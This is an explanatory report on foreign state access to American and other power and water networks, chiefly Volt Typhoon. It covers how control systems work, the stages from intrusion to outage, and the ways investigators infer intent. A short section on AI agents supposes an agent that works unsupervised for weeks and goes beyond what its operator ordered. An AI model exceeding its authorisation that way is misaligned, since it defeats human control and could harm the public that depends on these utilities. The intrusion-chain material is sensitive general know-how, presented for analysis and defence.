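# State Access to Foreign Power and Water Networks, and the Prospect of a Coordinated Shutdown by AI Agents

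## How power and water systems are controlled, and the steps from intrusion to outage

Electricity and water supply are critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would harm a whole society. Computers run most of the equipment in both. Intruders used such computers to black out part of Ukraine in 2015, and American agencies have since found Volt Typhoon, a group they tie to the Chinese state, inside the networks of energy and water companies in the United States. Officials and researchers fear a coordinated shutdown, in which attackers time the disruption of many sites to do more harm than separate local outages would. Advances in AI have increased that fear, because software that can plan and carry out an intrusion could do work that has so far taken teams of specialists.

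An intruder who breaks into a power company's computers still has much to do before causing an outage. How much depends on how the utility controls its machines and, for electricity, on the physics of the grid.

### Office network and control network

A utility runs two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) covers office systems such as email, staff accounts, billing and business servers. Operational technology (OT) runs physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, applies the term to any programmable device that monitors or changes something in the physical world, from the servers in a control room to the electronics in a substation.

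An office can restart a server or install a security update overnight, but a water plant or substation runs continuously, so its engineers plan any stoppage days or weeks ahead and test each software change before installing it. Office computers last three to five years, while control equipment often lasts 10 to 15. Many plants therefore depend on operating systems that the manufacturer no longer supports, and some devices have no encryption or password protection. An intruder who reaches the control network may find weaker security than in the office, but much less familiar equipment.

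Control systems were once isolated from other networks and ran on specialised hardware. Utilities later connected them to their office networks so that office staff could see production data and engineers could repair distant sites without travelling. NIST advises utilities to put a buffer zone with firewalls between the two networks and to give staff separate accounts for each. Without these protections, an attacker can use a stolen office password to get into the control systems.

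### From a command to a moving breaker

Most equipment works through control loops. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with a target value and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, a pump motor, or a breaker (a heavy switch that connects or cuts an electrical circuit). If the tank is low, the controller starts the pump. The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that operates a machine directly. The loop repeats without an operator, at intervals that range from milliseconds to minutes.

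Operators monitor the process on screens, where they can also change a target value or send a command. In a system spread over a region, such as a power network, a control centre polls the controllers at its remote sites every few seconds or every minute and can send them new targets. Engineers call this supervisory control and data acquisition, or SCADA.

An order to open a breaker passes from a screen through a control server and a communications line to a controller, and an intruder can interfere at any of these points. The intruder can take over the screen and give orders as an operator would, or change the controller's program. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), an analysis of how attacks on industrial equipment unfold, also describes attackers who falsify the readings so that operators see a normal plant during the attack.

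Some plants have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, which brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. Engineers traditionally kept these systems physically apart from the ordinary controls. Some newer designs combine the two, and NIST warns that a skilled attacker could then reach both. Other safeguards contain no software, so no command sent over a network can switch them off. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and a mechanical governor limits the speed of an engine. A worker can throw a breaker by hand, and a dial gauge still shows the true reading when the screen is wrong.

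Safety systems keep vessels from bursting and people from harm, which makes lasting destruction difficult. They do much less to keep the service running, since a plant that has shut itself down safely still delivers no power or water. Assante and Lee therefore list deliberately triggering a safety system among an attacker's possible objectives. Hand-operated devices are slower to use because someone may have to drive to a remote site, and a person reacts more slowly than an automatic control.

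### Keeping a grid in balance

A power grid stores little electricity compared with what its customers use, so generators have to produce power as it is used, whereas a town can keep hours of water in a tank. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, compares each of the continent's four main grids to a single large machine in which all the generators turn in step. The machine's speed is the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. The frequency drops when customers draw more power than the generators supply and rises when they draw less.

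Generators fail every day, and the grid makes up for the loss in stages. For the first few seconds, the spinning mass of the remaining generators gives up some of its energy, which slows the fall in frequency. Governors, the speed controls on each generator, then raise output. A typical setting would raise output by the generator's full capacity for a 3 Hz drop, so a 0.06 Hz drop adds about 2 percent of capacity. Governors halt the fall within about a minute. The control centre then adjusts power stations to bring the frequency back to 60 Hz over the next ten minutes or so, and operators line up reserves for the next failure.

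When a shortfall is too big for these measures, automatic relays cut off blocks of customers within seconds or fractions of a second to keep the rest supplied, which is called load shedding. These relays are one type of protective relay, a device that measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a breaker when the value leaves a set range. Protective relays also guard generators, lines and transformers, and they can act without waiting for the control centre. Each one protects its own piece of equipment, but when it disconnects a generator, the rest of the grid has to make up the lost power, which can push other equipment past its limits. A failure that spreads by itself this way is called a cascade.

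Spain and Portugal lost power in a cascade on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by grid operators and regulators from across Europe, found many interacting causes, chiefly weak voltage control, none of them an intrusion. At 12:32:57 generators supplying 355 megawatts (MW) disconnected around Granada. Voltage rose, and at 12:33:16 another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, followed a second later by 928 MW across several provinces. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada loss, the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had all disconnected.

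Load shedding operated, but it is meant to correct a shortage of power, and the problem here was excess voltage. Cutting off customers tends to raise voltage further, because lightly loaded lines run at higher voltage. About 42 percent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which lower voltage, was still not in use. Staff had to connect it by hand and ran out of time.

An intruder who could push a grid into a bad enough state would not have to disconnect every customer, since the relays would cut off most of them. Reaching that state is hard, because grid operators run their systems so that the loss of any single power station or line leaves the others working. Taking control of one site will therefore seldom be enough. Most water systems are local, so a failure in one town does not spread to the next. But they need electricity, so a wide blackout can stop treatment works and pumps over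 a large area.

### The chain from intrusion to outage

Assante and Lee divide an attack on a control system into two stages. The first is an intrusion that resembles ordinary spying, and the second is building, testing and launching the attack itself. These two stages break down into six steps.

1. Entry to the office network, through a deceptive email, a stolen password or an unrepaired flaw in a device that faces the internet.
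2. A hidden stay. The intruder sets up footholds, meaning access that will work again later, and gathers passwords and documents. Careful intruders live off the land: they work with the network's own tools and accounts instead of malware, so security software finds little out of place.
3. Crossing to the control network, by way of shared accounts, an engineer's remote connection or a supplier's maintenance link.
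4. Learning the process: which breaker feeds which district, how the pumps behave, how the safety devices would respond. The intruder also prepares and tests the means of attack.
5. Disruption, when the intruder sends the commands that stop the service.
6. Keeping the service down while staff try to restore it.

An attack takes fewer steps if a utility leaves its controllers directly on the internet, because an intruder can reach them without going through the office network.

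Entry and disruption can each take minutes, but attackers may spend months or years hidden in a network between the two. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, deceptive emails had probably given the attackers their first access by May 2014, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a case study from a programme on the security of control systems. The blackout came 19 months later, on 23 December 2015, when the attackers struck three distribution companies within 30 minutes of one another. They may have spent part of the 19 months waiting, so the work itself could well have taken less time. There is no fixed limit on how long attackers can stay hidden. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, reports signs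 that Volt Typhoon had kept footholds in some networks for at least five years.

Learning the process is the step human teams have found hardest to speed up. Knake estimated in *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, an older memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the whole effort would take a team with a broad range of skills many months, if not years. Assante and Lee explain that the work is slow because each plant has its own layout and engineering. Attackers have to work out a method from stolen documents and then test it on similar equipment, which they may have to buy. They do most of this on their own premises, where the utility cannot see it. Experimenting on the live plant would avoid this work but risk discovery. Knocking a control system offline takes far less preparation than steering a process so that it damages a chosen machine.

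Staff can sometimes restore service quickly. After the 2015 attack, Ukrainian crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within three to six hours, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Its analysts cautioned that utilities with more automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way. Knake reported that most experts expected American utilities to have difficulty switching to manual operation. Even so, an attacker who wants an outage to last days has to obstruct the repair or break equipment that takes a long time to replace.

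### Espionage, pre-positioning and attack

Espionage is gaining access to collect information. Pre-positioning is maintaining access to another country's infrastructure to disrupt it in a future crisis. Disruption temporarily stops a service, while destruction physically damages equipment, so recovery requires repairing or replacing it.

From inside a network, espionage and pre-positioning look almost the same. In both, intruders enter, stay hidden, and copy passwords and network diagrams. A substation diagram is useful both to a foreign engineer who wants to build a substation and to an officer who plans to switch one off. The difference is the intruder's intent, which investigators have to infer from the choice of victims and from what the intruder leaves alone. Volt Typhoon's members gained working accounts and then did little except look around and renew their access. From this pattern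 and the choice of victims, CISA and its partners concluded with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning. The reasoning is sound but not conclusive, because a patient spy may also keep quiet, and a government may hold access before it has decided how to use it.

Intruders can also cause disruption by accident. Assante and Lee note that control equipment is so fragile that a simple search for devices on the network can knock out communications, which the victim could mistake for an attack. Pre-positioning also doesn't mean that an intruder is ready to strike. Someone with a foothold in the office network still has to reach the control network and learn how the physical process works before they can carry out a planned outage. A headline about foreign hackers "in the grid" may refer to intruders who have only reached the office network or to those who are ready to cause an outage.

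### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a sequence of actions with software tools. In an intrusion, these would be the tools a human hacker uses, such as a command line or a network scanner. Ordinary malware follows instructions its author wrote in advance, whereas an agent chooses each action based on the result of the last, so a failed login or an unfamiliar device doesn't necessarily end the attempt.

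AI agents can work under different degrees of human control. In some operations, a person picks the target, sets the tasks and approves the important steps, and the agent does the work in between. In others, the agent receives a broad goal and works for hours or weeks without anyone approving its steps. The operator may have intended this, or the agent may go beyond the operator's intent and do things no one ordered. The victim may see the same traces in every case, although who is to blame differs. A state could also combine these arrangements by letting agents find and enter networks on their own while requiring an official to give the order to open a breaker.

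## Chinese access to American utility networks

Volt Typhoon is the best-documented case of a foreign state apparently pre-positioning in American power and water networks. Since 2023, technology companies and government agencies have published a good deal about what the group did after it broke in, but much less about why it did so or how close it came to the machines that deliver power and water.

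### Microsoft's disclosure and the hijacked routers

Microsoft (2023) publicly disclosed the group on 24 May 2023. It had found Chinese state-sponsored intruders in critical infrastructure organisations in Guam, an American territory in the western Pacific, and elsewhere in the United States, and said they had been active since mid-2021. The victims included utilities as well as communications companies, manufacturers, shipping and construction firms, and government bodies.

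Microsoft concluded with moderate confidence that Volt Typhoon was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. It said the group typically spies, and thought it intended to keep spying while staying hidden for as long as possible. Power and water were not yet the main worry.

The intruders entered through internet-facing security devices, took passwords from them and used those to sign in to other machines as an employee would. They used tools already on the machines, typing commands by hand and sometimes repeating one with small changes. They sent their traffic through hacked home and small-office routers to hide its origin.

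Hundreds of those routers belonged to what researchers called the KV Botnet, a set of hijacked devices under one operator's control. Most were old Cisco and NetGear models whose makers no longer issued security updates. In December 2023 the FBI used a court order to delete the malware from routers in the United States and block their contact with the devices that ran the botnet. The Justice Department said in a January 2024 press release, *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, that restarting a router would undo the FBI's changes and leave it open to a new infection.

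The operation took away some of the group's cover, but its access to victims' networks had to be removed one victim at a time. Public exposure didn't stop the botnet's operators for long either. Lumen, an internet backbone company, had publicly described the botnet that same December. Lumen's *KV-botnet* reports that one part of it, used mainly to scan for targets, was then inactive for about 15 days.

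### The February 2024 advisory

Microsoft had acknowledged that it could not see all of the group's activity. The American agencies could see more because they had investigated inside victims' networks. In February 2024 CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, with partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, confirmed that Volt Typhoon had broken into the office networks of multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater. The victims were on the American mainland and in territories including Guam. The agencies found evidence that the group had kept access for at least five years, which put the earliest break-ins around 2019, about two years before Microsoft's starting date.

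The agencies also expressed high confidence in their assessment of the intruders' purpose, compared with Microsoft's moderate confidence. Their concern extended beyond communications with Asia, which Microsoft had focused on, to the physical operation of several sectors.

Their account shows how much work the group put into keeping its access. Before a break-in, it studied the organisation's network and key technical staff. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a sign-in would look odd. It repeatedly copied the central database that holds the usernames and scrambled passwords of everyone on a network, and probably unscrambled the passwords on its own computers. At one victim it likely took the database from three servers over four years, and at another it returned for a second copy within nine months. People change their passwords and leave their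 jobs, so an intruder who wants to be able to return needs up-to-date copies.

Some victims were small organisations with weak security that served larger organisations or important places. Among the partner governments, Canada's cyber agency thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than to American infrastructure, but expected a disruption in the United States to harm Canada too because the two countries' systems are closely connected. Australia and New Zealand thought similar activity could reach their own infrastructure.

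### The Littleton utility

Littleton, Massachusetts, is a town of about 10,000 people whose public utility supplies electricity and water. On a Friday in November 2023, its general manager, Nick Lawler, got a call from someone who claimed to be from the FBI and wanted him to click on a link. Lawler suspected a scam. The caller told him that the utility was one of about 200 critical infrastructure organisations that Volt Typhoon had hacked, according to the American Public Power Association. Federal agents arrived the following Monday.

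The intruders had used a weakness in a firewall that an outside security contractor had not finished updating. The network was flat, so anyone with an administrator's account could reach all of it, and it carried both office and control traffic. The utility had begun installing sensors on its control network a month or two earlier, and these helped it confirm where the intruders were going. Federal officials then asked to keep watching the intruders, so the utility left its network exposed for about another month.

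Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial control systems, investigated the break-in and later published the case. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports, with details from the company, that the intruders had been inside since February 2023, for more than 300 days. That count presumably includes the month of watching, since February to late November is slightly less than 300 days. The intruders had collected information on the operating procedures for the utility's control equipment and on the physical layout of its grid. Dragos thought this information could show the group exactly where to strike if it ever decided to attack.

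Dragos wrote in its case study that the stolen information did not include sensitive customer data. The utility rebuilt its network from scratch and isolated the important parts from one another. Because Dragos published the case study to promote its products, its account of its own performance warrants some skepticism. Lawler independently described the FBI's visit and the intruders' presence, so these core facts are better supported.

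### Silent Train

Volt Typhoon remained in American utility networks despite the publicity. Dragos found that it kept attacking utilities through 2025, and that a partner group, Sylvanite, was breaking into organisations and handing it the access. According to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, Sylvanite's targets were in North America, Europe, South Korea, Guam, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia, in industries including water, power generation and transmission.

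On 28 October 2026 Lumen's research unit, Black Lotus Labs, described the KV Botnet's successor, which it called Silent Train. Volt Typhoon had begun building the network before the FBI's operation in December 2023 and relied on it more heavily afterwards.

Silent Train exists only while someone is using it, whereas a botnet has a fairly stable set of devices that defenders can find and clean. An operator connects from a rented server outside the United States, through hacked devices abroad and then at least one in the United States, so the victim sees what looks like domestic traffic. There can be six relays between operator and victim. After the session the operators clean up, and early on they restored the relay devices to their original state. The group could assemble a new chain in under two minutes and used it for about four hours on average, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s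 covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). Michael Horka, the lead researcher, said Silent Train is very hard to disrupt because there isn't one network to take down.

The group reserved these chains for its most sensitive work, including break-ins, password theft and copying data out, and did its scouting by other routes. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) describes attacks that used several zero-days, flaws the makers did not yet know about. Many of the flaws were in the "control plane", the software a company uses to manage its computers and the links between its offices, not its pumps or breakers. Whoever takes over this software can reach many machines at once, without the step-by-step search that usually gives an intruder away.

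Black Lotus Labs has sent hundreds of notifications to victims over about three years. The victims include organisations in water, energy, transport, aviation and emergency services, as well as telecommunications providers, defence contractors, government bodies and universities with military ties. The group targeted one to five victims per session, often just one. It most often chose victims in Hawaii, California and Texas, which host major military installations and networks that support American operations in the Indo-Pacific. The researchers consider this consistent with pre-positioning in networks that would matter in a crisis in that region.

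Horka warned against treating the findings as "a complete census" of the group's activity. Lumen identifies sessions by a pattern in the traffic it can see, so it would miss any that took another route or looked different. The total is also a poor measure of how many utilities the group entered. Most of the targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site Nextgov. The original story, DiMolfetta's *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (2026), also reported that the group had affected utilities and Energy Department facilities, citing two anonymous sources.

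### The other disclosures of 2026

American agencies issued three other warnings about Chinese hacking in 2026, and not all of them concerned sabotage.

In April, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described how Volt Typhoon and another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon, build covert networks out of hacked routers and other internet-connected devices. The warning concerned concealment, which is as useful for espionage as for sabotage.

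In the August case, which was about spying, the Justice Department seized three internet domains belonging to QTFY, a group that worked for a private company in Nanjing. Its clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army, according to Security Affairs' *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure*. QTFY's QScan platform searched for vulnerable devices and broke into them, and its QTRouter platform disguised the traffic. On one day in 2024, QScan handled more than two million scanning and attack tasks.

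QTFY, a China-linked hacking group, targeted utility companies as well as federal agencies. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* lists the Departments of Energy and Justice, the Federal Reserve, NASA and three of the Energy Department's national laboratories among the victims. Officials treated the operation as espionage, although the title of the FBI's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with the NSA and the military's Cyber National Mission Force, could suggest another Volt Typhoon. Lumen's *The infrastructure quartermaster*, a study of QTFY's tools, also describes the users as espionage operators. Even so, a service that sells access and disguise to an army could support sabotage later.

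In the October advisory, CISA, the FBI, the NSA and foreign partners identified Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company, as a supplier of tools and infrastructure for hacking campaigns and said it also broke into networks itself. American authorities had earlier disrupted a botnet of more than 200,000 devices that hackers working for the company had infected. The victims named in the advisory were government, manufacturing, healthcare, law enforcement and education organisations, which suggests spying more than preparation for a blackout. However, ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, on Beijing-linked actors who embed themselves in infrastructure, including operational technology, to disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing".

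Dragos's work gives Butera's remark some support. The advisory ties Integrity Tech's methods to Flax Typhoon, and Dragos tracks an overlapping group it calls Azurite. Azurite, whose targets include electric power companies, seeks long-term access to the workstations that engineers use to program control equipment, and copies network diagrams, alarm data and process information. An attacker would need this kind of material, but the link to Integrity Tech is uncertain because Azurite and Flax Typhoon may not be the same group.

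### How investigators infer purpose

The agencies inferred Volt Typhoon's purpose from its behaviour, above all its choice of victims, its interest in control systems and its apparent indifference to most other information. No one has published an order from Beijing to prepare an attack on American utilities.

Littleton is the clearest example of an unlikely target. Its utility owns no power stations and is not part of the bulk electric system, the high-voltage network that serves whole regions. Tim Haugh, who led the NSA and US Cyber Command, said in CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says* that access to such a place offered no economic advantage or foreign intelligence and would be useful only in a crisis or conflict.

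The intruders' interest in control systems shows in what they stole from a honeypot, a decoy that a company had set up to look like part of its real network. Hot Air's *Volt Typhoon* (2024), a post on an American political blog, quotes an account of the theft by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI. Within 15 minutes, the hackers had stolen data about control and monitoring systems, and they ignored the financial and business files. The decoy is a useful test because the intruders could choose what to take, but it is a single case, and Wray did not name the company or say how prominently each kind of file appeared.

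The agencies' third reason was that the group took little besides passwords. In 2024 they cited industry reports that it went quiet after stealing them and did not take other data. Later findings have weakened this point. The group copied documents at Littleton, and Dragos saw it take mapping data on energy systems in many other cases. Lumen also found it using Silent Train to copy data out of victims' networks. A narrower claim about utilities remains, which Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, made to reporters in February 2026. In press coverage reposted by SoylentNews, he said that nothing the group took was useful for stealing intellectual property, and that everything it learned was useful only for disrupting or destroying the sites.

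### Other explanations

Lee's "only" is too strong, because a military intelligence service would want much of the same material. Planners in Beijing would want to know which substations and water works serve American bases, whether they meant to attack those sites through a computer network, strike them with missiles, or just estimate how fast American forces could leave port. Such reconnaissance explains well the mapping data and the focus on Hawaii, California, Texas and Guam. It also explains the repeated intrusions, since maps go out of date.

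Pure reconnaissance is a weaker explanation for the attempts to log in to control equipment. The agencies saw the group test whether suppliers' default passwords would open such devices. Working passwords would be much more useful to someone who may want to operate a breaker than to a planner who wants a map of the grid. An intruder might still try a password out of curiosity about the device behind it, so the tests count against pure reconnaissance without ruling it out.

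Ordinary espionage is enough to explain many of the Silent Train victims. Spies would target government offices, defence contractors, telecommunications providers and military-linked universities first. Cisco's researchers reported on the same day as Lumen that a group using much the same relay infrastructure had stolen session data and encryption keys from network equipment, which would help someone read a company's traffic. McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, noted that officials see the same targets as useful for both intelligence gathering and physical disruption. The argument from low-value victims therefore applies to the small utilities, but not to everything Volt Typhoon does.

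A small utility like Littleton's may have no intelligence value, but it has almost no military value either, because a blackout there would not delay any ships. Haugh argues that trouble at home would draw American attention and resources away from a crisis in the Pacific. That would require disruptions in many towns at once, which is at least compatible with the figure of about 200 victims. Alternatively, the group may scan widely and enter wherever it finds an unpatched firewall, in which case the choice of Littleton is weak evidence of anyone's plans. The intruders' activity over the following months is stronger evidence, and they spent part of that time collecting grid layouts and operating procedures.

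Officials called the QTFY operation espionage even though it had targeted utilities and the army was among its customers. They evidently do not label every Chinese intrusion into infrastructure as sabotage, which makes their judgement on Volt Typhoon somewhat more credible.

Beijing may be keeping open the option of an attack without having decided to carry one out. This explanation fits the record best, since it accounts for the intruders' patience, the renewed passwords, the control-system documents and the mixture of victims. It would still be pre-positioning, and a utility would have to remove the intruder whether or not an attack was planned. Dragos counts Volt Typhoon among the groups able to develop and test an attack on control systems, but in discussing Littleton it wrote of "when, or if" the group would use that ability.

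### China's denials

China publicly denies hacking American infrastructure. In April 2024 it published a report that disputed Microsoft's findings, and its foreign ministry said that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang with no state backing. Chinese officials also accused American intelligence agencies and security companies of inflating the threat to win budgets and contracts. But American officials reportedly took remarks by Chinese officials at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva as a tacit admission.

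The ransomware explanation fits the evidence badly. Ransomware gangs lock or steal data and demand payment, usually soon after breaking in. Volt Typhoon's intruders stayed for years, ignored financial files in the honeypot and repeatedly went back for passwords. The charge of self-interest is more reasonable, since agencies need budgets and Dragos and Lumen sell security services, but it can't explain Littleton, where the utility's own staff saw the activity in their logs.

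The Littleton logs show that there was an intruder, but they do not by themselves show that the intruder worked for China. That attribution depends on evidence that the agencies have mostly not made public. Several governments and security companies have reached the same conclusion, and CISA lists six other names under which researchers track the group. But these governments and companies share information, and the 2024 advisory relied on industry reporting for some of its points, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of fully independent investigations would be.

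### How far into the control systems

The access to American utilities that the agencies have confirmed is mostly to office IT networks. In 2024 they assessed that Volt Typhoon was positioning itself on these networks so that it could later move to operational technology. The Record blurred this distinction when it reported that, according to American authorities, the group's goal was to place hackers on operational technology networks.

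The advisory contained some evidence of deeper access. In one confirmed case, the intruders had moved from the office network to a control system and could have moved to a second. In some others, stolen passwords would have let them into control systems or security cameras. They had also looked through saved remote-login settings that may have given them access to critical systems. The agencies did not identify the control system that the intruders reached. In a utility, the term could cover anything from a substation to the cooling of a server room, and the advisory lists both cooling and critical energy and water controls among the things such access could disrupt.

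Littleton falls between the two. Dragos found the intruders moving between machines "close to" the control equipment, and CBS News reported that investigators caught them before they had operational control. But the network was flat and carried both kinds of traffic, so little separated the intruders from that equipment.

Dragos reported that Volt Typhoon went further in 2025, when it began to interact directly with devices connected to control networks and to steal sensor and operational data. Lee told reporters that the group was getting "inside the control loop". If so, the group has gone beyond the point where most intrusions stop. But copying a sensor's readings is much easier than making a machine do something harmful, and it is unclear from Lee's phrase whether the intruders could also send commands. Dragos is the main source for these claims, and it named no victims and gave no count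 of them. The anonymous accounts of trouble at utilities over the past year are compatible with its findings but do not describe control systems.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Littleton was the only hacked utility CBS News found that would talk about it. The victims' logs and the evidence for attribution are not public, so researchers have to trust the agencies or a few companies. The total number of victims is unknown, and American officials have said that any figure they gave would probably be too low. The FBI's figure of 200 in 2023 and Lumen's hundreds of notifications cannot be added together, because no one has published how much the two lists overlap.

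Some of the missing information may not exist. Lee said there are hacked sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". In Lee's view, several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the group, but many water utilities will never have the skills to look for it.

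## Access by other states, and access through foreign-made equipment

Other states besides China reportedly have access to foreign power networks. American prosecutors and security companies have documented a long Russian campaign against energy firms in the United States and Europe. Journalists have reported American access in Iran and Russia, and China accuses the United States of similar intrusions.

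This section sorts cases into five grades of evidence. A case is admitted if the responsible government has confirmed it, indicted if prosecutors have charged named people, and technically documented if investigators have published what they found in victims' networks or traffic. It is reported if it comes from unnamed sources, usually officials talking to journalists. The weakest grade is alleged, which means a government has made the claim but outsiders can't check its evidence. Volt Typhoon's intrusions are technically documented, although most of the evidence tying the group to the Chinese state is secret. No government has openly admitted any of the other cases.

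### American access in Iran and Russia

Mazetti and Sanger (2016), in *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*, described Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and crucial parts of its power grid if talks over the country's nuclear programme failed and war began. At its height the planning involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel and cost tens of millions of dollars. An NSA hacking unit was responsible for getting into Iranian networks and staying there, and the military's Cyber Command would have carried out the attack. They placed implants, hidden software that could monitor a network and, on the president's order, attack it. The government shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear deal.

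The planners had doubts about it, partly because their knowledge of how Iran's networks fitted together was sketchy. They warned that cutting large parts of the grid could seriously affect civilians, and that a grid is easier to turn off than to restart.

The public accounts of Nitro Zeus come from unnamed sources. A documentary team learned of it from current and former participants, and the *New York Times* confirmed the outlines in separate interviews. The White House, the Pentagon and the office of the intelligence director declined to comment, saying they never discuss military contingency plans. Participants described the operation's purpose, which investigators of Volt Typhoon had to infer, but unlike with Volt Typhoon, no one has published traces of the implants from an affected network. It is also unclear from the accounts how many implants were in Iran's power grid and whether the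 Americans removed them after the deal.

Reports of American access to Russia's grid also rely on anonymous sources. In November 2016 NBC News reported that American military hackers had penetrated the grid, Russian telecommunications and the Kremlin's command systems, citing a senior intelligence official and top-secret documents. Election Law Blog's *Wow story from NBC News* shared the report but warned that it might be deliberate misinformation aimed at deterrence.

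On 15 June 2019, after three months of interviews with current and former officials, the *New York Times* reported that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's grid and other targets, partly as a warning to Moscow. According to WTOP's *US ramping up cyber attacks on Russia* (2019), the officials said American reconnaissance probes had been in the grid since at least 2012. A classified document had given the head of Cyber Command the power to conduct offensive online operations without the president's approval. At the time of the Nitro Zeus reporting, only the president could authorise an offensive cyberattack.

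President Trump denied the story and called it "a virtual act of treason". His denial carries less weight than it normally would, because two administration officials believed he had not been briefed in detail. The reported reason was a fear that he might countermand the operation or reveal it to foreign officials (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump calls newspaper report on Russia power grid hacking by US ‘treason’*, 2019). The newspaper that broke the story had described it to the government before publication, and national security officials raised no concerns. That newspaper also said there was no evidence that the United States had activated the code.

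The officials may have been unconcerned because they thought the article would do no harm, or because they wanted Moscow to read it. CERT-EU's *US & Russia mutually targeting their power grids* (2019), a memo from the cybersecurity team of the EU's institutions, treated the access as alleged and judged that even the way it became public was probably part of an effort to deter Russia. Days before the story came out, the national security adviser, John Bolton, had said publicly that the United States wanted to tell anyone who attacked it online "You will pay a price", as The Hill's *US ramping up digital attacks on Russia’s power grid* (2019) reported. Officials who wanted to send that warning had a reason to leak the story if it was true, but also to exaggerate it.

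Statements from Russia's Energy Ministry and the Kremlin did not confirm that there was American code in the grid. The ministry said that the grid had "a high level of protection", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Energy Ministry Says Grid Is Safe, Despite Report on U.S. Cyberattacks* (2019). Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that a cyberwar against Russia might be a hypothetical possibility if American agencies were acting without their president's knowledge. TASS's *US cyberwar against Russia is hypothetical possibility, says Kremlin spokesman* also quoted him as saying that vital parts of the economy were under continuous foreign attack.

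### Russia's Dragonfly campaign

The evidence against Russia is stronger. Researchers have tracked one group under names including Dragonfly, Berserk Bear and Energetic Bear. American prosecutors say it is part of Center 16, a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* sets out the allegations, which prosecutors made public in March 2022.

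Between 2012 and 2014, the hackers broke into companies that make control-system equipment and software, and hid malware called Havex in genuine software updates. When customers installed the updates, the malware gave the hackers a way back into their networks and searched for more control equipment. The hackers used these updates, along with deceptive emails and websites, to infect more than 17,000 devices in the United States and abroad. *Dragonfly*, an account of the early campaign by the security company Symantec, lists grid operators, large power generators and pipeline operators among the targets. Most of the victims were in the United States, Spain, France, Italy, Germany, Turkey and Poland.

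From 2014 to 2017 the group chose its victims more narrowly. It sent deceptive emails to more than 3,300 people at over 500 companies and other organisations, and planted password-stealing scripts on websites that energy engineers visited. It got into the business network of Wolf Creek, which operates a nuclear power plant in Kansas, but the computers on that network had no direct connection to the control equipment.

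Accounts differ on how close the group came to such equipment elsewhere. According to The Citizen, Symantec said in 2017 that the group had reached the operational systems of energy companies in the United States, Turkey and Switzerland and might be able to sabotage them. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), written with the FBI and the Energy Department, is more cautious. It concludes that the group copied layout diagrams and other control-system documents from office networks and "possibly" from operational ones.

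Researchers have documented this case technically and prosecutors have brought charges, neither of which is true of the reported American operations in Iran and Russia. Symantec and other researchers exposed the group in 2014, before the United States publicly blamed Russia for energy intrusions in March 2018. The charges against three FSB officers remain allegations, and a trial is unlikely because the men lived in Russia. Prosecutors said the access would have allowed the Russian government to disrupt systems at a time of its choosing, a weaker claim than that it had decided to do so.

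Later events make the intention look more serious. In July 2026 Britain and the EU's member states blamed Center 16 for the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy system, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by Poland's national cybersecurity team, CERT Polska, had found that the attackers' relay devices largely matched those of the Dragonfly group. The attack was the first destructive act anyone had publicly attributed to the group. If the attribution is right, a group that had gathered information for more than a decade turned to sabotage, so years of quiet access are poor evidence that an intruder only wants to spy. But according to SoylentNews, Dragos attributes the attack to a different group, which overlaps with a unit of Russian military intelligence.

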